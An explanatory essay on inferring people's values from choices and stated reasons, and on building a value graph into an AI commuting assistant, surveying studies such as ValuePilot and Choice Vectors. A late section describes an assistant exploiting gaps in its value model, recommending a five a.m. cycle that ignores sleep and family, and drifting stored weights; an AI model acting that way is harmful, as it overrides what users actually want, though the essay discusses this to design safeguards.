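Even a record of what someone would do in every situation does not determine their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann explain behaviour using two unknowns, a reward function that represents what the person wants and a planner that turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour can only test the two together.

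For example, here are two accounts of the commuter:

| Account | Car | Train | Bicycle | How the commuter chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes driving and chooses well | 1 | 0 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest score |
| Likes cycling and always errs | −1 | 0 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest score |

Both accounts predict that the commuter will drive every day and take the train when the car is unavailable, so removing an option doesn't distinguish them. But they lead to opposite advice. A system that accepts the first account would help the commuter find a parking space, while one that accepts the second would try to get them to cycle.

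The second account is about as simple as the first, so we can't rule it out for being more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account, and switching between these two accounts only requires reversing the scores and the rule for choosing. An account in which the commuter wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, "drive, or else take the train", is close to the simplest possible. A realistic account, with all the commuter's biases, is probably longer. The researchers prove the results about the strange accounts for any reasonable programming language, but their claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable.

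Their poker example is less far-fetched. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. We could watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but that helps only if we assume she uses what she knows to get what she wants.

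### The assumptions researchers add

Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions "normative assumptions", because they concern which preferences are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make them about one another all the time. Researchers have tried several kinds:

- **Noisy rationality:** people choose better options more often, but sometimes slip. The logistic choice model assumes this by requiring k to be positive. Reversing the sign of k and of every score would leave all its predictions unchanged.
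- **Specific biases:** people make particular mistakes, such as planning only a short way ahead or giving too much weight to immediate rewards. The software estimates the bias and the preferences together.
- **A flexible planner:** the software starts with noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit the person's behaviour.

Noisy rationality works for occasional slips but not for a mistake that someone repeats every morning. If the commuter drives for a month out of weak will, the logistic model will infer that they prefer driving. A model of specific biases could do better, but its designer has to decide in advance that the evening plan represents the commuter's values and the morning decision is the mistake. Someone else might call the evening plan wishful thinking.

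Asking the commuter which of their choices were mistakes would give useful information, but it wouldn't remove the need for assumptions. Answering a question is also behaviour, so there is always an account in which the commuter hates exercise and consistently misreports it. People's judgements about their own values and rationality also vary with the framing of the question.

### How far stated choices differ from real ones

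Economists have measured one kind of error in what people say, called hypothetical bias. It is the difference between choices in an imagined situation and choices with real consequences. Researchers often measure it by asking what people would pay for something and comparing the answers with what people pay when the payment is real.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, combined 28 studies that used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real value was 1.35, though a few ratios were much higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, which covers 462 observations from 87 studies, reports that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two. The two figures may differ partly because a few extreme ratios can raise an average a lot while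 barely affecting a median.

The commuter's swing weights imply that they would pay €4 a day for ten more punctual trips in every 100. If they would really pay only €2, money matters twice as much relative to punctuality as the model assumes. If they overstate what they would pay for health and low emissions by the same factor, only the weight on money needs correcting. Doubling it from 0.16 to 0.32 and rescaling all four weights gives money a weight of 0.276 and keeps the other three in proportion. But the system shouldn't apply an average correction to everyone, because the size of the bias varies so much between studies. Offering the commuter a few real choices, such as paying €2 extra for a faster train, would be better.

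Researchers also try to reduce the bias by reading people a "cheap talk" script, which warns them about it before they answer. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, reviewed 172 articles that published their scripts. Twelve tested whether the warning worked. Three found that it did and four had mixed results. Some of the positive results show only that people offered less after the warning, which doesn't prove that their answers became more accurate. In a study of apples that included real purchases, the warning significantly lowered what people would pay for one attribute only, and some bias remained.

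The bias isn't universal. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* reviews studies of how much less people value a reward when they have to wait for it. People treated delays similarly whether the money or food was real or imaginary. In one study, however, smokers were less willing to wait for cigarettes when the cigarettes might be real. This suggests caution about stated choices that involve temptation. For example, the commuter may find it easier to reject an imaginary warm car than a real one on a cold morning.

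### Comparing choices with reasons

A system can compare people's choices with the reasons they give for them, instead of comparing their statements with later behaviour. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues did this in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), using a 2020 survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The survey's 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one choice. Annotators identified the values in 3,229 explanations. The researchers used the five most common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

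The method starts with a table of the values relevant to each policy, based on everyone's explanations. Suppose someone gives 70 points to energy storage and 30 to leaving the matter to the market. The table links storage to cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination, and the market to cost-effectiveness, leadership and cooperation. Adding up the points gives cost-effectiveness 100, nature and self-determination 70 each, and leadership and cooperation 30 each.

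Now suppose the person explains only their choice of storage and mentions only self-determination. The method infers that cost-effectiveness wasn't a reason for that choice and subtracts the 70 points cost-effectiveness got from it. It then uses the explanation to break the tie between self-determination and nature, so self-determination comes first.

Two evaluators read participants' choices and explanations and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined choices and explanations matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as a method that used choices alone. But the choice-only method was a weak baseline. It ranked cost-effectiveness first for everyone because the table linked that value to all six policies. Explanations alone did almost as well as the combined method, which is unsurprising because the evaluators had read the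 same explanations. The evaluators also agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the participants which values mattered more to them.

The researchers also developed a strategy for deciding whom to question. For each person, the software ranks the values once from their choices and once from their explanations. It then asks the people whose two rankings differ most whether it has understood their explanations correctly. In the test, the researchers used the annotators' labels to simulate the replies, and the strategy did no better than choosing people at random.

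One likely reason is the way the method measures disagreement. A pair of values adds 2 to the distance between the rankings if its order is reversed, and 1 if the values are tied in only one ranking. Someone whose explanations mention none of the five values has ties in all ten pairs. Their distance can therefore be 10, above the average of 8.0, even though they haven't contradicted themselves. The strategy did tend to select people who had written few explanations.

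A personal system could avoid this problem by counting only reversals. It could also use the comparison to decide which of the person's choices to ask about. If the commuter explains ten journeys and mentions health every time they drive, the system should ask about the journeys they drove.

### Which evidence should win

A system that is supposed to help a commuter can't define whatever they do as what they most want, because they could then never make a mistake. Hausman (2012) argues against the view, which it quotes from the economists Gul and Pesendorfer, that "utility maximization" and "choice" mean the same thing in the standard approach. Choices may still be all that a planner needs to predict traffic on a new road.

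Liscio and colleagues give priority to reasons. They follow the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who thinks valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If so, people's values should appear in their explanations. A more demanding view counts only the preferences a person would have after careful thought, with all the relevant information and no errors in reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there seems to be no easy way to find out what those preferences are. If other people decide which of someone's actual preferences to ignore, paternalism is hard to avoid.

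Berka and colleagues argue that a system meant to help people change can't learn their values from their current behaviour. People who already acted exactly in line with their values wouldn't need help to change. This is a good argument against treating the commuter's driving as decisive, but other behaviour can still be informative. A commuter who drives every day may also have bought a bicycle, looked up safe routes and set an earlier alarm, which is evidence that they want to change. The argument also doesn't show that statements are accurate, since people may say they want to change because it sounds good.

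The most reasonable approach is to favour neither kind of evidence by default. A travel log is more reliable than the commuter's memory of how often they drive, but the commuter is better placed to say whether they regret driving. The system should therefore consider how each piece of evidence is likely to be wrong before deciding what to change.

### A procedure for handling a mismatch

1. **Check the record.** Make sure the commuter made the journeys and that they are typical. A week of driving with a broken ankle says little about ordinary weeks.
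2. **Check the options.** Find out whether the commuter could have cycled on those days, including whether they had a safe route and somewhere to change.
3. **Check their beliefs.** Ask how long each journey takes, what it costs and how healthy it is before showing them the model's figures. The commuter may be right and the model wrong.
4. **Check the system's influence.** Vary the order of the options at random, and compare days with and without a recommendation.
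5. **Ask for an explanation.** Show the commuter the conflict without suggesting which side is wrong: "You rated health highest and drove on all 20 workdays. What explains that?"
6. **Run a small test.** If several explanations remain, choose an observation that they predict differently, and get the commuter's agreement first. They could try cycling for a week, for example, or record their plans each evening.
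7. **Correct only what was wrong.** If the commuter exaggerated how much health matters, lower its importance weight. If cycling wasn't possible, correct the list of options. If they had a false belief, give them the right information and keep the weights. If the app influenced their choices, leave those choices out when estimating the weights.
8. **Keep two records if the conflict remains.** With habit or weak will, the system can store a high chance of driving for its predictions and a high weight on health for its advice. The commuter decides which record the advice should follow and can change that decision later. If the cause is still unknown, the system should mark the weight on health as uncertain and ask again when something changes, such as a new job or a new cycle lane.

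## Using the model in an AI system that advises or acts

Suppose the commuter has decided which record the advice should follow and asks an assistant how to get to work tomorrow. The assistant has to use the stored graph to answer, and it may also have permission to buy a ticket.

### From a question to a recommendation

1. **Detect the context.** The assistant checks the forecast for snow and the calendar for an important meeting.
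2. **Retrieve the relevant part of the graph.** It needs the four travel values, their weights and any conditions that apply, but not the commuter's views on job offers.
3. **List the options.** These are the bicycle, the train and the car, plus anything new, such as a hired scooter.
4. **Estimate the impacts.** It looks up fares and travel times and converts them to the stored scales.
5. **Combine.** It calculates a score for each option.
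6. **Check fixed limits.** It removes options that break the law or override other people's claims, whatever their scores.
7. **Advise, act or ask.**

On the day of the meeting, the car scores highest and the train comes second. If the commuter has promised the car to their partner, the assistant removes it from the options and recommends the train. Because the assistant calculated the scores before removing the car, it can also tell the commuter that the promise rules out the highest-scoring option. The commuter may then want to ask their partner to swap days.

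A language model can now do the first four steps, and ordinary code can do the arithmetic. The sixth step needs both, because code can enforce a rule but the language model has to detect when it applies. Many assistants don't divide the work this way and instead give the language model everything they have stored about the user.

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested whether AI systems act on the preferences they remember. They gave 16 systems conversations that revealed 1,000 preferences of invented users. For each preference, they asked whether the system remembered it and separately set a task in which it should matter. For example, a system might confirm that a user has a pollen allergy, but plan a spring picnic without considering it. The best system, which used Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it remembered. Systems did worst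 on preferences about health.

The researchers then examined 722 failures by Mem0, a system that stores short facts extracted from conversations. In 31% of them, the model succeeded once it had the right piece of conversation, so the fault was in retrieval. In 53%, it succeeded only when the researchers stated the preference outright. In the other 16%, it failed even then. A graph could help with the second group because it records preferences explicitly, but only if they are extracted correctly.

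These figures probably overstate the problem for current assistants, because Mem0 ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. The test also required an answer to reflect the preference better than the same model's answer without memory, so an ordinary answer that already suited the user could count as a failure.

A language model can also introduce errors when it fills the graph. *HGP* (2026), a design for storing personal memory on the user's own device, has a model extract facts such as "likes basketball" and rate its confidence in each. A direct statement gets at least 0.90. "I went to play basketball yesterday" gets 0.70–0.89, although one game is weak evidence of a lasting preference. The confidence score is also not an importance weight, because a system can be 95% sure that someone likes basketball without knowing whether they would give up an hour's sleep to play.

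### When to ask

The assistant should ask when a condition is unknown and the answer would change the winner. If it doesn't know whether the train will be late, it has no reason to ask on an ordinary day, because a delay can't make the train beat the bicycle. Snow and the meeting do matter:

| | No snow | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| No meeting | Bicycle | Train |
| Important meeting | Car | Car |

The order of the questions also affects how many the assistant has to ask. If it asks about the meeting first and there is one, it can recommend the car without asking about snow. If it asks about snow first, it always has to ask about the meeting as well.

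A question may not be worth the interruption even if the answer could change which option scores highest. Suppose there is no meeting and the chance of snow is 5%. If it snows, the bicycle scores 0.192 less than the train, so recommending the bicycle without asking has an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.192 = 0.0096. On the commuter's scale €1 is worth 0.02, so this is about 50 cents. If the chance of snow is 40%, the expected loss is nearly €4. The assistant should look up whatever it can first, and ask only about things that only the commuter knows.

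Acting needs a stricter rule than advising. The assistant should ask the commuter for approval before buying a nonrefundable ticket, unless the commuter has already approved purchases of that kind. It should do so even if no unknown condition would change which option ranks highest.

### ValuePilot

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that carries out the middle steps for household situations. It uses six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. GPT-4 wrote the training data and scored each possible action on the relevant values, from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly supports it). Human reviewers then removed poor examples, leaving 11,938 situations and about 100,000 actions. A smaller language model learned from these to score new situations and actions.

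The user rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1. A formula pushes the ratings away from the middle, so that 0.8 becomes 0.95 and 0.3 becomes 0.12. The system then adjusts each action's score on each value:

adjusted score = 0.7 × score + 0.3 × match

match = 1 − |size of score − importance|

A score's size is its distance from zero, so −0.5 and 0.5 both have a size of 0.5. The system multiplies the result by a factor between 0.5 and 0.73, which depends on how much the situation involves the value. Finally, it compares the actions in pairs on each value, weights the comparisons by importance, and ranks the actions by their average lead over the others.

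Ignoring the sign can make harm to a value count for less than an equal benefit. For someone who rates security at 0.8, an action that scores 0.5 on security gains 0.5 over a neutral action, but one that scores −0.5 loses only 0.2. Suppose this person cares just as much about curiosity, and the situation involves both values equally. Exploring an unfamiliar place scores 0.5 on curiosity and −0.5 on security, while staying put scores 0 on both. A weighted sum would give both options the same score, but ValuePilot recommends exploring.

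To test the system, the researchers asked 40 people to rate the six values and then rank the possible actions in 11 situations. ValuePilot's first choice matched the person's 46.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5, the best of the language models tested. The paper calls the difference an 8.13% relative improvement, but it is 8.13 percentage points. ValuePilot scored 73.2% and GPT-5 69.2% on a measure of how similar their whole rankings were to the person's.

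ValuePilot's accuracy depended mostly on the importance ratings. It matched only 31.8% of first choices without them, but still matched 43.5% without the match adjustment. Leaving out the adjustment would therefore avoid the problem with harm and lose little accuracy.

The comparison with people has some weaknesses. Participants ranked the actions with their stated values in mind, which probably made them easier to predict than they would be in daily life. The researchers also didn't report how often the most popular action would have matched participants' answers. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *ValuePilot*, Luo, Lam and colleagues (2025) wrote that testing had shown 0.3 to be the best weight for modelling human decisions. If they tested it on the same 40 people, the result somewhat overstates how well the system predicts people's decisions.

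### Choice Vectors

A system can also use preferences to change how a language model writes. Watson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Choice Vectors*, propose a design with three main parts:

- **Binary choices.** The user answers about ten questions, each a choice between two statements, such as "Keep communication casual and friendly" and "Maintain professional distance".
- **Steering vectors.** A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The system records these numbers for a warm reply and a cold one, and subtracts one set from the other. Adding the difference while the model writes should make new replies warmer.
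- **A knowledge graph.** A node might record that the user puts honesty before politeness in direct messages, and link to a steering vector for blunt honesty. If a rule in the graph forbids sarcasm at work, it overrides any vector that encourages sarcasm.

The researchers tried the questions on 20 people, who usually finished within three minutes. Several participants also supplied examples of text they liked and disliked, which the researchers used to make steering vectors for two old models, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. About 70–85% of participants thought the vector brought the style closer to what they wanted. If all 20 took part, that is 14 to 17 people. If they had each answered yes or no at random, 14 or more would have said yes about 6% of the time. The result is mild evidence that the vectors improve style, but it doesn't show whether the system makes better decisions.

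Only a handful of advanced users tried the graph. They liked seeing how the system weighed their preferences, but building a graph took too long for casual use. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the graph. It also describes a separate "superego agent" that checks plans against general rules and personal limits. For example, it would stop a hospital system from planning a blood transfusion for a patient whose religion forbids one. Watson and colleagues describe these uses only as proposals.

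### Selecting values for each question

Poole and Jahanbakhsh combine steering with a profile from Schwartz's questionnaire. Their system measures each value's score from the user's own average and multiplies it by the value's relevance to the question. It then instructs the language model to emphasise the two values with the highest results and play down up to two relevant values that the user ranks below average.

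Suppose the commuter scores 0.6 on achievement, 0.9 on security and −0.4 on care for nature. They ask whether to accept a job with a long drive, and the system gives these values relevance scores of 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each value's score by its relevance gives 0.6, 0.45 and −0.4, so the model should emphasise achievement and security and play down care for nature. If the system wrongly gave security a relevance of 0, the advice would leave it out, however much the commuter cares about it.

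Responses matched the person's priorities better with selected values than with the full profile or demographic information. The order was the same with a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with correlations of 0.354 for selected values, 0.214 for the full profile and 0.067 for demographic information. Adding steering vectors to the selected values raised the original Llama model's correlation from 0.372 to 0.478, though extra training helped more.

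The stronger methods also lowered ratings of the reasoning in the responses. A language model rated it 4.0 out of 5 without personalisation, but 3.4 with selected values and extra training. Human readers' ratings fell less, from 4.1 to 3.9. The methods also worked less well for people who put power or achievement first, perhaps because the underlying models tend to give cautious, prosocial advice.

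Using more personal information doesn't always improve an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred answers that used memories of the user in 38.7% of comparisons and answers without them in 41.9%. When the researchers told the models to personalise more aggressively, annotators preferred answers without memories more often, in 49.3% of comparisons.

### Advisers that share the user's reasons

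Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured which values a response expresses, not whether it recommends the right option. An assistant could talk about the commuter's health at length and still recommend the car. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people want an assistant to agree with them in the values it expresses or in the option it recommends.

They gave 121 people in the US and UK a short version of Schwartz's questionnaire, then showed them eight dilemmas. In one, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For someone who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement, they argued as follows:

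| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches both | Go to the party | It shows care for the friend | 31% |
| Matches the decision | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Matches the reasons | Stay at home | The friendship will last better if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

The last column shows how often people chose each kind of adviser to ask, across all eight dilemmas. People may like to hear a case for the other option in terms they care about. But the researchers inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Yao and colleagues found that such questionnaires predict the order of people's values in a particular situation only slightly better than chance. Some participants may therefore have chosen the third adviser because they agreed with its decision.

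When the participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, they no longer preferred the third adviser. They refused all three advisers in 12% of cases when they would only consult one, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting questions used the same six tasks, so the difference between 12% and 38% is the clearest evidence that people want more control when an AI acts.

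The choices were hypothetical, so the study shows which advisers people say they would use. It doesn't show whether they would follow the advice or notice when it was wrong. Still, an AI system that matches someone's values doesn't necessarily have their permission to act. The commuter's assistant could present the best case for the runner-up alongside its recommendation, and ask separately which tasks it may do on its own.

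### A graph, a text profile or a trained model

A system can store the same person's values as a graph, as a page of text, or as changes to a language model's internal numbers. Each has different strengths:

| | Weighted graph | Text profile | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Applies the weights exactly, but ignores whatever they leave out | Keeps nuance, but the language model may overlook it | Can learn patterns that nobody stated |
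| Inspection | Shows how each weight affects the result | Easy to read, but doesn't show how the model used it | Difficult |
| Correction | Change a number or a condition | Edit a sentence and check that the advice changes | Usually needs new examples or training |
| Cost | Slow to build, cheap to run | Cheap to build, but the model has to read it each time | Expensive to train |
| Portability | Other software needs the same scales and definitions | Works with almost any language model | Usually tied to one model |

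No 2026 study appears to directly compare a graph of weighted values with a text profile of the same person. The closest tests compare ways of storing facts from past conversations, and their results are mixed.

*Does Memory Need Graphs?* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a graph with a flat list of summaries, facts and keywords. In the harder version of the test, which had longer conversation histories, the graph found more of the relevant conversations. When GPT-4o could read those conversations in full, it answered 75.4% of questions correctly with the graph and 63.8% with the list. When it could read only the extracted notes, the graph did slightly worse, at 59.2% compared with 62.0%. A value graph should therefore keep the person's own words next to each weight.

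In *EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026), GPT-4o scored 0.619 when given the full text of all the conversations, while a graph scored 0.537 and a system that retrieved similar passages scored 0.481. The graph came first only on questions that joined different areas of a person's life, by 0.653 to 0.629. There were only 30 such questions, so that lead could easily be chance.

Graph systems also vary widely in how well they recall preferences. In Feng and colleagues' test, the graph system Zep recalled 53% of the preferences that users had stated outright, while Mem0 recalled 98%. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that building a graph often requires costly work by a language model and may lose detail. Watson and colleagues, who favour graphs, concluded from their review that plain text is still the most reliable way to give preferences to a language model.

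Another advantage of text is that most people can edit it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) makes this point about its own text profiles, and warns that a system that retrieves facts by similarity can miss when they applied or whether they were private.

Combining the graph with a written summary seems best for the commuter. The graph can hold the weights, conditions and fixed limits, and code can calculate the scores. The assistant can then write a short summary of the relevant parts of the graph for the language model and include the commuter's own explanations. If the commuter corrects the summary, the assistant should update the graph too, so that the two stay consistent.

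### Options that exploit a gap in the model

Suppose the assistant can suggest departure times as well as vehicles, and it recommends leaving by bicycle at five in the morning. The commuter gets full exercise, always arrives on time, pays nothing and produces no emissions, so the option gets the maximum score of 1. Leaving that early also means missing breakfast with the children and losing two hours' sleep, but neither lowers the score because the graph has no node for family or sleep.

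The missing values did no harm when the choice was among three vehicles at the usual time. They matter now because the assistant can search for options that do well on the recorded values, and it may find one that does badly on everything else. A longer search makes this more likely.

Searching through more options also magnifies ordinary errors. Suppose several options are equally good, and the error in each score is random with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the top-scoring of three options will score about 0.085 too high, and the top-scoring of 100 will score about 0.25 too high, which is more than the bicycle's usual lead over the train.

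The assistant should treat an unusually high score as a reason to check the option before recommending it. For the five o'clock departure, it should compare the plan with journeys the commuter has made, list everything that would change, and ask the commuter whether any of those changes matter. It can also limit its search to familiar kinds of option, set minimum levels for things like sleep, and suggest a one-day trial before a lasting change. These safeguards may still fail to reveal the missing value, so the assistant shouldn't carry out unfamiliar plans without approval.

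### Persuasion and drifting weights

Poole and Jahanbakhsh point out that advice matching someone's values is also likely to be more persuasive. A train company that knew the commuter's weights could advertise the walk to the station as exercise. It could advertise the same train to a different commuter as the cheap option, and neither would see that the message was tailored. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recommend telling users when a system has adapted content to their values. The commuter should also know who is paying for the recommendation and be able to see the same options without personalised descriptions.

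An assistant can also change the stored values unintentionally. Suppose it raises the raw weight on health by 5% each time the commuter accepts a recommendation to cycle. After 20 acceptances, health's share of the total weight rises from 0.32 to 0.56, although the commuter has said nothing new. The higher weight leads to more recommendations to cycle, and so to more acceptances.

Watson and colleagues describe a similar problem with steering vectors, where repeated requests for directness could make a model much blunter than the user wanted. They suggest capping the strength of each vector, letting small adjustments fade, and asking the original questions again from time to time. Besides leaving out choices it influenced, the assistant should show the commuter any proposed change to an importance weight in the graph next to the old number, and wait for confirmation before applying it.

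### Keeping the record private

The graph shows what a person would give up and what they would want in return. A company that knew the commuter would pay up to €4 a day for better punctuality could charge them €3.90 for a more punctual service it sells to others for €2. An employer could find out how little someone cares about achievement, and a political campaign could find out which arguments would persuade them.

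Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a system should use such profiles only with informed consent that the person can withdraw. Storing the graph on the commuter's own device, as *HGP* does with personal memory, also reduces the risk. But if the assistant sends the whole graph to a language model on a company's servers, local storage offers little protection. The device could do the scoring itself and send only what the model needs, such as "compare the bicycle and the train, and mention exercise".

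The assistant can also leak private information, which *PersonaMem-v3* lists among the failures of the systems it tested. If the assistant drafts a message to the commuter's boss about arriving late, it shouldn't mention the asthma that explains the weight on clean air. Each node therefore needs a record of who may see it and for what purpose, and the assistant should check drafts against those limits before sending them.

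Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* that a conclusion can remain in use after the system has deleted the conversation that supported it. If the commuter deletes a conversation about asthma, the assistant also has to find the higher weight on clean air that it inferred from that conversation. If each weight is linked to its evidence, the assistant can find the affected weights, remove those that rest only on the deleted conversation, and recalculate the rest. If it has also used the conversation to train a model, removing the conversation's influence may require retraining the model.
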